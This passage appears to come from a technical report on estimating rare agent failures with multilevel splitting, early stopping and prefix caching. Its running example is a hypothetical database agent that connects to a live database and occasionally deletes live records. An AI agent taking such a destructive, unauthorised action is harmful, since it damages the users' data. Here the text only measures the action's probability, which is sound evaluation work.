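The difference comes from where the branches start. A branch from a randomly drawn prefix fails with probability $p$, like a full run. It uses less compute than a full run, but the evaluator needs at least as many branches as full runs, which leads to the ceiling of $1/c_s$. Of 10,000 such branches, about 9,900 continue runs that never connected to the live database, and the evaluator can expect only one failure in total. When the evaluator branches only the connected runs, as multilevel splitting does, 1 branch in 100 fails. The ceiling no longer applies because each branch is a hundred times as likely to fail as one from a randomly drawn prefix.

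## How many levels to use and how much to split at each

The two-level procedure for the database agent has one intermediate level, the connection to the live database. The agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching that level, and from there a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the target event. More levels would make each stage easier to pass, but each extra stage requires another batch of runs. The best number of levels depends on how much compute a run in each stage takes, which for agents is more than the textbook formulas assume.

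### The precision of several stages

Suppose there are $m$ levels, counting the failure itself as the last, and the evaluator starts $n$ runs in every stage. Each run passes its stage with the same probability $p_0$, so $p=p_0^m$. The fraction of runs that pass a stage, $\hat p_k$, then has mean $p_0$ and variance $p_0(1-p_0)/n$, which gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat p_k^2]}{p_0^2}=1+\frac{1-p_0}{n\,p_0}$$

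If the fractions are independent, the expected square of their product is the product of their expected squares. The relative variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\left(1+\frac{1-p_0}{n\,p_0}\right)^m-1\;\approx\;\frac{m(1-p_0)}{n\,p_0}$$

L'Ecuyer and colleagues outline this calculation and note that the approximation holds only when $n$ is much larger than $(m-1)(1-p_0)/p_0$. With four levels, $p_0=0.1$ and 1,000 runs per stage, the exact formula gives a relative variance of 0.0365 and the approximation gives 0.036, so the relative standard error is about 19% either way.

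This calculation, like the earlier one for two levels, assumes that all states at a level are equally likely to lead to failure. When they aren't, the variance has a second term for the differences between states. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) separates this term from the one above. The second term is large when levels predict failure poorly, a problem covered in a later section.

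Cérou and Guyader (2014) point out in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that equal probabilities are best when the evaluator can place the levels freely. Each stage contributes $(1/p_k-1)/n$ to the relative variance, and for a given product of the $p_k$, the sum of the $1/p_k$ is smallest when all the $p_k$ are equal. Two stages of 1/100 together contribute $198/n$. Stages of 1/10 and 1/1,000 have the same product but contribute $1{,}008/n$, about five times as much.

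### The best number of levels when every stage run costs the same

The simplest cost model charges the same amount for a run in any stage, however many stages there are. The procedure then costs $mn$ such amounts, and multiplying by the relative variance gives

$$\frac{m^2(1-p_0)}{p_0}$$

The number of runs $n$ has dropped out, so the best design doesn't depend on the budget. To find the minimum, write $y=\ln(1/p_0)$. Since $m=\ln(1/p)/y$, the expression becomes $(\ln(1/p))^2\,(e^y-1)/y^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

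$$y\,e^y=2(e^y-1)$$

The solution is $y\approx1.594$, so the best conditional probability is about 0.2 and the best number of levels is about $0.63\ln(1/p)$. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Lagnoux (2006) derived this result for a fixed splitting factor. *Rare Event Simulation for Steady-State Probabilities via Recurrency Cycles* (2019) obtains the same constant in a related problem.

The best $p_0$ doesn't depend on $p$, so an evaluator who doesn't know how rare the failure is can still aim for levels that about one run in five passes, and keep adding them until the runs start to fail. The number of levels needed grows slowly as the failure gets rarer. Lagnoux's rule gives 6 stages for a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 17 for 1 in a trillion.

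Many texts recommend $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ instead of 0.2. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give this figure, which they credit to Garvels and Kroese. In their derivation, they replace $1-p_0$ with 1 before optimizing. The quantity to minimize is then $m^2/p_0$, which is proportional to $e^y/y^2$ and has its minimum at exactly $y=2$. The replacement is accurate when $p_0$ is tiny, but at the optimum $1-p_0$ is about 0.8. Even so, a design with $p_0=0.135$ needs only about 3% more compute than one with 0.203.

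Efficiency generally changes little around the optimum, as an illustrative calculation for $p=1/10{,}000$ shows. In this calculation, every stage run uses as much compute as a full trajectory, so sharing prefixes saves no compute.

| Levels | Chance of passing each | $m^2(1-p_0)/p_0$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive Monte Carlo) | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 396 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 144 | 69 |
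| 6 | 0.22 | 131 | 76 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 138 | 72 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 199 | 50 |

Four to eight levels are all within 10% of the best. Two levels are far too few, but they already give most of the improvement over naive Monte Carlo.

Lagnoux and Lezaud also consider when another level is worth adding. An evaluator can decide this without knowing $p$. Let $\beta$ be the chance of passing a stage. Cutting the stage into two halves that are equally likely to be passed replaces $(1-\beta)/\beta$ with $4(1-\sqrt\beta)/\sqrt\beta$. The two are equal at $\beta=1/9$, so the evaluator should leave a stage whole if more than about 1 run in 9 passes it. Only 1 in 100 runs that reach the database connection go on to the deletion, so that stage is well worth dividing.

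### Choosing the splitting factor

Fixed effort requires no further choices. With a fixed splitting factor $c$, an average of $a=c\,p_0$ of a run's branches reach the next level, so each stage has on average $a$ times as many runs as the one before. Glasserman and colleagues proved that, as the event gets rarer, the method remains efficient only if $a=1$, which keeps the expected number of runs the same at every stage.

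The following illustrative figures are for four levels with $p_0=0.1$ and 1,000 starting runs.

| Splitting factor | Expected runs in stages 1 to 4 | Total | Expected failures | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000, 500, 250, 125 | 1,875 | 12.5 | 37% |
| 10 | 1,000 in each | 4,000 | 100 | 19% |
| 20 | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | 15,000 | 800 | 13% |

With a factor of 20 the estimate is more precise, but the procedure uses almost four times the planned budget. At equal compute, factors of 5 and 20 are equally bad. Lagnoux's variance formula makes the work-normalized relative variance

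$$\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}a^i\right)\left(\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}a^{-i}\right)$$

and replacing $a$ with $1/a$ merely swaps the two sums. In both cases the evaluator needs 1.76 times as much compute as with a factor of 10.

That is tolerable, but the penalty grows quickly with the number of levels. With twelve levels, each reached with probability 1/10 from the one before, a splitting factor of 5 leaves an average of half a run in the last stage, so most attempts die out before then and give an estimate of zero. A factor of 20 puts about two million runs in the last stage alone. At equal compute, the penalty is 57-fold in either case. Lagnoux and Lezaud call these two dangers "premature death" and "prohibitive cost".

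Glasserman and colleagues measured this on a simulated queueing network. The event was a queue growing to 40 jobs before the system emptied, which has a probability of about 2 in $10^{15}$. They ran each splitting factor for 500 seconds of computing time. In theory, the best factor was 5.4. The error margin was 6% with a factor of 5 and 7% with a factor of 6. With a factor of 3, it was 182%, and the estimate was less than half the true value. With a factor of 9, it was 113%. The program completed 490,000 starting runs with a factor of 5 but only 1,150 with a factor of 8, because simulating the descendants of each starting run took so much time.

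Even rounding the splitting factor can make runs die out. In a version with a level at every queue length, the ideal factor was 2.33. Rounding it to 2 left only about 0.001 surviving runs per start at the end and gave an error margin of 20%. Choosing 3 branches a third of the time and 2 otherwise cut the margin to 6.3%. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the weights use the average factor.

Fixed effort keeps the number of runs from growing out of control, but if the stages are small, every run in a stage can still fail to reach the next level. With 20 runs per stage and $p_0=0.1$, this has a 12% chance of happening at a given stage, and a four-stage procedure has a 40% chance of producing an estimate of zero. With a thousand runs per stage, this is practically impossible.

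### When extra levels make the stages shorter

Charging the same amount for every stage run is too pessimistic if levels divide a trajectory into shorter stretches. Suppose instead that each run stops after $1/m$ of a trajectory, whether or not it has reached the next level. All the stages together then cost $n$ trajectories however many levels there are, and the work-normalized relative variance is

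$$\frac{m(1-p_0)}{p_0}=m\left(p^{-1/m}-1\right)$$

This keeps falling as $m$ grows, toward a limit of $\ln(1/p)$. That limit agrees with the limiting variance that *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Bréhier, 2015) gives for infinitely many levels. For a failure with probability 1 in 10,000, the limit is 9.2, which corresponds to a gain of about 1,086.

For the same $p$, the best number of levels can be six or infinite, depending on how much compute each stage run is assumed to take. Lagnoux allows this compute to be any decreasing function of the chance of passing and gives examples where the best number of levels is finite and others where it is infinite. For a simple random walk, the compute per stage run approaches zero as the next level gets closer, and infinitely many levels are best. If the compute per stage run is instead $1/p_0$, which never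 falls below 1, the best $p_0$ is about 0.52 and the best splitting factor is about 2. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that the developers of RESTART also changed their recommended $p_0$ from $e^{-2}$ to 1/2 after a more careful analysis. This fits the pattern of shorter stages favoring more levels, because RESTART keeps its stages short by killing most branches as soon as they fall back below the level where they began.

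A real branch also has a cost that doesn't shrink with the stage. The evaluator has to restore the sandbox and load the earlier conversation into the model, whether the branch then runs for two steps or for twenty. Call this fixed cost $r$, in units of one trajectory, and for simplicity charge it to every run. The work-normalized relative variance becomes

$$\frac{m(1-p_0)}{p_0}\,(1+m\,r)$$

The table gives its value for $p=1/10{,}000$, again as an illustrative calculation. Lower is better.

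| Levels | Chance of passing each | No fixed cost | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 108 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 86.5 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 112 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 10.7 | 27.7 | 181 |

With $r=0.05$, equivalent to two steps of the 40-step database agent, about a dozen levels are best. With $r=0.5$, seven or eight are best. As $r$ grows further, the fixed overhead dominates and the best number returns to about six, the same as when all stages take equal compute. A later section covers measured restore times, which determine where a particular evaluation falls between these cases.

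### The cost of finishing runs that miss

We can add two levels to the running example, one before the database connection and one after it. Suppose 1 trajectory in 10 finds the live database's password at step 10. Of those, 1 in 10 connects at step 20, 1 in 10 of the connected runs switches to a mode that allows changes at step 30, and 1 in 10 of those deletes live records at step 40. This gives four evenly spaced levels with $p_0=0.1$, and the overall probability of deletion is still 1 in 10,000.

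If every stage run used a quarter of the compute of a full trajectory, the work-normalized relative variance would be 36. For naive Monte Carlo it is 9,999, so branching would be about 278 times as efficient.

But the evaluator can stop a run after a quarter of a trajectory only if the run has reached the next level or certainly never will. The example puts each event at a fixed step to keep the arithmetic simple. The evaluator doesn't know about these fixed steps, and an agent that hasn't found the password by step 10 might, for all the evaluator knows, come across it at step 35. A run that misses therefore usually has to go on to the end. Since 9 runs in 10 miss, this is where most of the compute goes:

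| Stage | Starts at step | Cost if the run passes | Cost if it misses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Running each stage once now takes as much compute as 2.35 trajectories instead of 1. The work-normalized relative variance rises to $36\times2.35=84.6$, and the gain falls from 278 to about 118. To reach a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator needs 3,600 runs per stage, or about 8,460 units of compute. The two-level procedure needs 29,600 units, and naive Monte Carlo needs a million. Because the late stages now take less compute than the early ones, running them more often would be slightly more efficient. This allocation is covered in a later section.

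Finishing the missed runs also limits what more levels can do. With $m$ evenly spaced levels, the stage costs add up to

$$p_0+(1-p_0)\,\frac{m+1}{2}$$

The database agent's gain would be about 170 with eight levels, about 188 with sixteen, and only 194 with infinitely many. The limit was 1,086 without counting the compute used to finish runs. The example still uses four levels because eight would require the evaluator to find eight conditions that are easy to recognize and about equally hard to pass.

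### Letting the runs set the levels

An evaluator who has a graded score for progress, not just a list of milestones, can let the runs set the levels. In adaptive multilevel splitting, the evaluator finishes $n$ runs and records each one's highest score. The evaluator then discards the $k$ lowest runs and sets the new level at the highest score among them. Next, the evaluator starts $k$ replacements from the states in which the surviving runs first passed that level. The evaluator repeats these steps until enough runs have reached the failure, multiplying the estimate by $1-k/n$ each time.

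*Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) shows that when $k=1$, this method is the limit of using infinitely many, ever closer levels. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large samples, levels chosen during the run are as precise as optimally placed fixed levels. So the evaluator loses almost no precision by not knowing the conditional probabilities beforehand.

The method also makes better use of finished runs, because survivors keep their completed trajectories and only replacements need new compute. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) counts $n$ initial samples plus $k$ for each repetition. With $n=1{,}000$ and $k=1$, the database agent would need about $1{,}000\times\ln(10{,}000)$, or 9,210, replacements. If progress were spread evenly over the run, the average replacement would require simulating half a trajectory.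 The total would then be 5,605 units for a relative standard error of 9.6%, again a gain of 194.

This method suits agents less well than the physical systems it was designed for. Bréhier's analysis assumes a continuous score, so that no two runs tie, but an agent's progress often has only a few recognizable values, and then hundreds of runs may tie for the lowest. With $k=1$ the replacements also have to run one after another, which takes a very long time, though a larger $k$ shortens the wait. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gets a continuous score from a language model's internal activations, and its adaptive method produced fewer estimates of zero.

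### Stopping hopeless runs early

Finishing runs that miss the next level accounts for 57% of the database agent's compute, so stopping them early could save compute. Stopping a run doesn't reduce accuracy if the evaluator can prove that the run will never reach the next level, for instance because the task has revoked its access to the live system. In most cases the evaluator can only predict that a run will miss, so stopping it may reduce accuracy.

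Agent runs are predictable enough to make this attractive. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a model to predict success from a partial trajectory and stops the run when the prediction is confident. On one benchmark of tool-using agents, a 90% confidence threshold stopped 45% of runs early and saved 20% of all steps, and 84% of the predictions for the stopped runs were correct. On another, it stopped 37% of runs and saved 16% of steps, and 90% of the predictions were correct. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations can predict task failure from the first round of interaction.

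These methods are designed to save compute on ordinary tasks, where a few wrong predictions do little harm, but they bias failure-rate estimates. *EarlyEval* records the predicted score of a stopped run instead of its true score. If an evaluator did this with the database agent, a predictor that always predicted "no deletion" would be right 99.99% of the time, and the estimated failure rate would be zero.

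Controlling the predictor's error rate limits the bias but doesn't remove it. Ruan and colleagues let the user choose what share of the eventually successful runs must survive, and they test a target of 90%. In splitting, a successful run is one that reaches the next level, so losing 10% of these runs in each of four stages would make the estimate 34% too low. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent predicts that it can't finish within its budget. Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The same percentage-point drop in a stage that only 10% of runs pass would make the estimate 16% to 42% too low.

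The remedy is to stop hopeless-looking runs at random and reweight the survivors, which physicists call Russian roulette. The evaluator stops each such run with probability $1-1/s$ and multiplies its weight by $s$ if it survives. A run of weight 1 then has an average weight of $\frac{1}{s}\times s=1$, so the estimate stays unbiased even when the prediction that a run is hopeless is wrong. *PS-PPO* (2026) applies the same principle in reinforcement learning. It cuts training trajectories at a random point and divides the contribution of each step it keeps by that step's probability of being included, which must be above zero for every step. For the same reason, an evaluator must never stop a run with certainty because of a prediction.

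The stopping probability can depend on anything that has happened in the run so far, but not on what happens later, so a more confident prediction can justify a larger $s$. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example of how easily bias can arise. An evaluator might keep every third hopeless run, so that the number of survivors varies less than it would with independent coin tosses. If the count always starts at one, the first hopeless run never survives, which biases the estimate. Starting the count at a random point in the cycle removes the bias.

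For the database agent, suppose the evaluator checks each run at the step where runs usually reach the next level, and continues only 1 in 10 of those that haven't reached it. The compute for the four stages falls to 0.318, 0.295, 0.273 and 0.25. No run in the example reaches a level late, so the variance doesn't change, and the gain rises from 118 to about 245.

That is the best case. If a tenth of the successes in the first three stages came late, each late success that survived would count ten times, and the relative variance of those stages would double. The gain would be only about 140. Keeping 1 hopeless run in 3 would be better, with a gain of about 164. The best $s$ therefore depends on how accurate the prediction is, and an evaluator without evidence of its accuracy should use a small $s$.

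In experiments by L'Ecuyer and colleagues on a network of two queues, stopping runs early without adding bias made splitting about three times as efficient. The database agent can gain at most a factor of 2.35, because finishing the missed runs multiplies its compute by that much. Glasserman and colleagues accepted a small bias and discarded any run whose queue had shrunk by 10 jobs since the start of its stage. For a queue that had to reach 80, this cut the average length of a run from 75 events to 17 and the error margin from 22% to 12% in the same computing time.

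### Failures that are decided early

The calculations so far spread the levels evenly over the trajectory, but the danger may arise mostly in the first few steps.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where coding agents go wrong. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rebuilt the state after selected steps, and reran the agent at least eight times from each one. The fraction of these continuations that solve the task estimates the agent's chance of success from that step. They tracked this chance through 47 failed runs of one agent, with an average of 331 continuations per run, and called the step with the largest drop in this chance the decisive one.

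The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, while the agent was still exploring the code. For a second, weaker agent, with 60 failed runs, the median was 27%. The exact position is uncertain, because in simulations by Shen and colleagues their procedure found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. They studied ordinary failures on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Rare harmful actions could follow a different pattern. For example, an agent that deletes records in its last step might have been safe until then.

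If rare failures do follow this pattern, branches can share only a short prefix. A fork at 28% of the run leaves 72% for every branch, so forking every run there gives a gain of at most $1/0.72$, or about 1.4. Multilevel splitting is affected much less, because most of its gain comes from choosing which runs to continue. Suppose the database agent passes its four levels at 7%, 14%, 21% and 28% of the run, but the evaluator detects the fourth only at the end. The stages then take the compute of 3.32 trajectories instead of 2.35, and the gain falls from 118 to about 84. Even if every branch took the compute of a full trajectory, the gain would still be 69, as in the table for equal stage costs.

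To choose those runs, the evaluator has to recognize the early levels, and the results of Shen and colleagues suggest that this is hard. The decisive action was usually unremarkable. The agent was only reading something in 81% of cases, compared with 75% of all steps. Four language models read the transcripts of the 47 failed runs and tried to name the first mistake, but only 7 of their 188 answers picked the decisive step.

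Splitting works better when the chance of success declines gradually, because the evaluator can place levels along the decline, whereas a sudden drop may leave nowhere to put them. In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss, and in the other 30 the chance of success fell over several steps. The second agent's failures divided similarly, with 20 sudden and 40 gradual. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32. If the rare part of a failure is a single step like this, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, no level can divide it. The stage containing that step then contributes $999/n$ to the relative variance, however many levels the evaluator places before and after it.

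## What prefix caching saves

When a branch of the database agent starts after step 30, the model doesn't have to generate the first 30 steps again because they are already recorded. It does have to process this prefix as input before it can generate anything new, unless the server still holds the prefix's KV cache when the branch starts.

Naive Monte Carlo also benefits from prefix caching. Each step of an ordinary run can reuse the cache from the step before, and all runs on a task can share the cache for their common instructions. A fair comparison therefore uses caching for both methods, since otherwise it would credit branching with too much of the saving.

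### How a server finds and shares a prefix

The open-source inference servers vLLM (Kwon et al., 2023) and SGLang (Zheng et al., 2024) made prefix reuse common. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) describes how both keep the KV cache of a finished request so that a later request with the same beginning can skip that part of the prefill. When memory runs out, they evict cached blocks, usually those unused the longest.

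vLLM and SGLang look up prefixes differently. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, such as 16, and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's label. Two blocks with the same label therefore have the same tokens back to the start of the prompt. For a new request, the server computes the labels in order and reuses blocks until a label is missing from the cache. SGLang stores cached sequences in a radix tree, where sequences share a path until their first differing token. The server follows the new prompt down the tree as far as it matches.

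A server can reuse cached keys and values only up to the first token where two prompts differ, because the keys and values at each position depend on every token before it. If two 45,000-token prompts differ only in the fiftieth token, the server can reuse at most the first 49 positions, even though all the text after the fiftieth token is identical.

Branches can share one copy of a prefix in memory because they only read it and store their own new tokens elsewhere. In *Octopus*, Sha, Li and Zhao (2026) built a server for search agents that fork in this way. A fork copies none of the attention cache. The server counts how many branches use each block and can free the block when none do. Their model also has recurrent layers, which compress all the tokens so far into a fixed-size state and overwrite it with each new token. The server can't recover an earlier state from a later one, so it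 saves a copy at the fork and gives one to each branch.

An evaluator doesn't need a special server to reuse the computation for a shared prefix. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a training method that forks each attempt once into two continuations. Each continuation is an ordinary request that begins with the saved prefix, and the server's automatic caching reuses the work already done on that prefix.

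### The database agent in tokens

So far every step of the database agent has used the same amount of compute. Suppose instead that each of the 40 steps adds 1,200 input tokens, mostly tool results, and 300 generated tokens. A generated token costs 5 times as much as a fresh input token, and a cached token costs 0.1 times as much. At step $k$ the model reads $1{,}500(k-1)$ tokens from the cache, so the step costs

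$$1{,}200+5\times300+0.1\times1{,}500(k-1)=2{,}700+150(k-1)$$

in units of one fresh input token. The 40 steps add up to 225,000 units. Like the other figures for this example, these are illustrative calculations.

The first step uses 2,700 units and the last 8,550, although the agent does the same amount of new work in both. The difference comes from re-reading a long context. Real contexts can be even longer. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, the median step with a Claude model read 126,000 tokens from the cache and added only 857. Long contexts also slow generation. In sessions with OpenAI's Codex, the median speed fell from about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000.

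A branch from step 30 runs the last 10 steps, or 25% of a full run's steps. With a warm cache (the server still holds the prefix), the branch costs 78,750 units, or 35% of a full run. With a cold cache, the server processes 45,000 tokens at full price instead of a tenth of it, which adds 40,500 units and raises the branch's cost to 53% of a full run. Branching therefore saves 47% of the cost of a full run even without a cached prefix, and the cache saves another 18% of that cost.

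This lowers the maximum gain from sharing without selection, which is one divided by the fraction of a full run's compute that a branch uses. For a fork at step 30, the maximum is 4 when counted in steps, but in tokens it is 2.9 with a warm cache and 1.9 with a cold one. *R²-Searcher* estimates that branching produces about 1.5 times as many rollouts for the same compute, but this estimate needs the same correction because it assumes that every step uses equal compute. With the database agent's token use, one full run and two branches from random steps would give 1.4 times as many rollouts with a warm cache and 1.3 times with a cold one.

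Comparing a warm branch with an uncached full run is unfair and makes branching look far better than this. Without caching, the server processes the whole record afresh at every step, so a full run takes 1,278,000 units, 16 times as many as a warm branch. The true ratio is 2.9, because the full run could use caching too.

### Current prices

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed output at 5 times the price of input for its current models. Cached reads cost 0.1 times the input price on most of them, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's prompt-caching guide lists cached reads at 0.1 times the input price for most models since GPT-5.6 and 0.05 times for several newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

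Cheaper reads make a warm branch a better deal relative to a full run, but they also make a miss more expensive:

| Price of a cached token | Cost of a full run | Warm branch from step 30 | Cold branch from step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225,000 | 35% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 166,500 | 32% | 57% |
| 0.025 | 137,250 | 29% | 61% |

Both companies also charge for writing tokens to the cache. A write costs 1.25 times the input price for the shortest lifetime, which is 5 minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Anthropic charges 2 times the input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 2.5 times for 12 hours. Costs also rise when the provider doesn't keep the cache for the model's own output and processes it again as input at the next step. The traces in *TraceLab* suggest that this is usual for Claude and GPT-5.5. With both extra costs included, and reads at 0.1 times the input price, a full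 run of the database agent costs about 250,000 units. The branch costs 34% of that with a warm cache and 55% with a cold one, so the comparison hardly changes.

However, a bill only roughly indicates how much compute was used. OpenAI notes that the cache's minimum lifetime determines whether a request gets the cached price, but doesn't guarantee that the server reuses the stored values.

### The effect on multilevel splitting

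The four-level procedure for the database agent restarts runs at steps 10, 20 and 30. If every step takes the same compute, running each stage once takes as much compute as 2.35 trajectories, and the gain is about 118. However, the four quarters of a run use 15%, 22%, 28% and 35% of its tokens, so branches repeat the steps that use more tokens. Measured in tokens, the stages take as much compute as 2.65 trajectories with a warm cache, and the gain is about 105. If every branch starts with a cold cache, they take as much as 3.01 trajectories, and the gain is about 92.

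So if caching failed completely at the branch points, this evaluator would lose only about an eighth of the gain, because the failure wouldn't affect the choice of which runs to continue. An evaluator who forks every run without selection would lose much more, since a cold cache lowers the ceiling from 2.9 to 1.9.

### Measured savings

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured what caching saves when research agents answer questions by searching the web, with 40 independent sessions for each model and caching method. The best method for each model cut the cost by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46% for GPT-4o and nearly 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The time until the first word of a reply fell by only 6% to 31%. The sessions never branched, so naive Monte Carlo could get all of these savings. Each session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and an agent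 with shorter instructions might save less.

High hit rates are also normal without branching. The hit rate, the share of input tokens that the server takes from the cache, was 95.7% in the coding sessions of *TraceLab* and 94.2% in a public collection of autonomous coding runs that *TokTier* (2026) cites. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 86.4% for a company running its own vLLM server for coding agents.

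For tree-shaped rollouts, Sha and colleagues report a cache hit rate of 89.6%, measured over nearly 448,000 prefill batches. This is good evidence that a server can keep the cache working while agents fork and backtrack, but it doesn't show that branching beats separate runs, which reach similar or higher rates. The workloads also differ, since the agents in the tree-shaped rollouts open web pages of up to 8,000 tokens, all new to the server.

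The overall hit rate can hide the failure that matters here, a branch that starts with a cold cache. A full run of the database agent has a hit rate of 96%. A branch that starts cold at step 30 still reaches 89%, because only the first of its ten steps misses the cache, but it uses 50% more compute than a branch that starts warm.

Nakash and colleagues measured how much caching their method, DIVERT, makes possible by counting the share of tokens that lie in a prefix exactly shared with another run. For independent runs, the share was between 0.5% and 0.6% on all three sets of tasks. For DIVERT's branches, it was about 35% on the airline tasks, 42.5% on retail and 58% on telecom.

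Independent conversations often open with a similar login or routine question, but the wording differs, so a server can reuse almost none of the computation for these openings. Nakash and colleagues stress that these figures are not measured speed-ups, because they didn't test a server's speed or memory use. The figures for independent runs also probably leave out the instructions and company policy at the top of every prompt, because on the airline tasks 0.59% of an average conversation is only about 34 tokens, little more than a greeting. Both methods can cache the instructions and each run's own earlier steps, so the real difference in computation is smaller than these shares suggest.

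Runs that are similar but not identical can also save compute. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stores earlier answers to the same prompt and uses them as drafts. When the model's new text matches a stored passage, the server proposes the next few words from that passage, and the model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. The model rejects any word it would not have produced, so the distribution of its outputs stays the same. In training runs with a small model, this made generation up to 2.08 times as fast. An evaluator who runs one task thousands of times has many drafts, which naive Monte Carlo and branching could use equally easily.

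Some of the largest published speed-ups from shared prefixes don't apply to evaluation. *Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 6.2 times faster training on tree-shaped data, but its method speeds up the computation that updates the model, which evaluation doesn't include.

### Eviction while a stage or tool call runs

With fixed effort, a saved state must wait for its whole stage to finish. Agent runs can take half an hour, and a stage with more runs than machines takes several times that. In the *TraceLab* sessions, cache misses began once a session had been idle for more than 5 minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. A server that evicts the least recently used blocks first is especially likely to evict saved states, because nothing reads them while they wait.

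Long tool calls have the same effect on any run, branched or not. Once a request finishes, the server has no information about whether another will follow. If it evicts the database agent's cache during the tool call after step 30, rebuilding the cache takes 40,500 units, the same as for a cold branch, or 18% of a full run.

Several systems try to prevent this by holding the cache for a set time. *Continuum* (2025) weighs the work of rebuilding the cache and the delay of queueing again against the memory the cache would occupy. *SAGA* (2026) tracks how long each type of tool usually takes and, by default, keeps the cache long enough to cover 95% of calls, but shortens that time as memory fills up. *TraceLab* estimates that raising the limit on how long all caches are held from 1 minute to 1 hour would increase the hit rate from 85% to 99%, but idle caches would take up about seven times as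 much memory.

An evaluator can often accept the cache eviction at the end of a stage. If one branch from each saved state runs first and the rest start once it has rebuilt the cache, the state is reprocessed only once. With 10 branches from step 30, the branches use an average of 4,050 units each, or 37% of a full run instead of 35%. The gain of the four-level procedure would be about 103, compared with 105 if no branch started cold. OpenAI also offers a request that fills the cache without generating output, which serves the same purpose as running one branch first.

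A 12-hour cache lifetime makes less sense when there is only one long wait. It costs 2.5 times the input price. Letting the entry expire and writing it again costs 1.25 times the input price, and the evaluator pays that only for states it will branch from.

The order of the branches matters too. If the evaluator runs all the branches of one state before moving to the next, the shared prefix stays in use. Shuffling a thousand branches from a hundred states means the server has to hold many more prefixes at once.

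### Branches on different servers

A cached prefix is stored on a particular machine, and a branch sent to another machine must recompute the prefix. OpenAI routes requests with the same beginning to the same machine where it can, but traffic above about 15 requests a minute can overflow to others. An evaluator who launches 100 branches of one state at once far exceeds that rate. Some branches may also arrive before the first has written the prefix to the cache.

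Splitting a state's branches across machines adds more computation per branch when fewer branches share the state. If 100 branches run on 5 machines, each machine processes the prefix once, so the extra computation per branch is small. In the four-level procedure with 1,000 runs per stage, about 100 states get 10 branches each. If a state's 10 branches go to 10 different machines, every branch could have to process the prefix from scratch. An evaluator with its own servers can avoid this by sending all branches of a state to the same one.

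### Prompts that change

A timestamp or random identifier near the top of the prompt prevents the cache from matching anything after it. Lumer and colleagues used this to measure costs without caching, by putting a unique identifier at the start of the instructions.

An identifier that changes with every request makes both methods lose the cache, but one that changes with every run puts only branching at a disadvantage. A naive run keeps the same identifier for all 40 steps, so it can use the cache throughout. A branch with a new identifier has a prompt that begins differently, so it can't reuse the earlier run's cache. The evaluator should restore the old identifier along with the rest of the prompt. This also keeps the branch a true continuation of the earlier run, which the unbiased estimate requires.

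Some changes to the prompt are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's next prompt often alters the earlier tokens instead of only adding to them. Many systems delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Converting saved text back into tokens can also split the words differently from how the model first wrote them. Sha and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the tokens on the server and sending only the new messages. An evaluator can get most of the benefit by saving the exact tokens of each prompt with the state.

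Software between the agent and the model can also break the prefix match. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), three coding agents used the same model through the same provider. The provider served 92% to 98% of the input from its cache for two of them, but only 2% to 11% for Claude Code. Claude Code's rate was between 73% and 97% with other models, so the agent alone did not cause the low rate. The likely cause was a gateway that translated Claude Code's requests into another format.

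Caching rules can differ even between two models from one company. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a developer reported in July 2026 that requests with a long shared beginning and a new question at the end missed the cache on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's guide, this can happen because, starting with GPT-5.6, the server looks for matches only at certain breakpoints, usually the ends of messages. A branch should therefore start at the end of a message or at a breakpoint marked by the evaluator.

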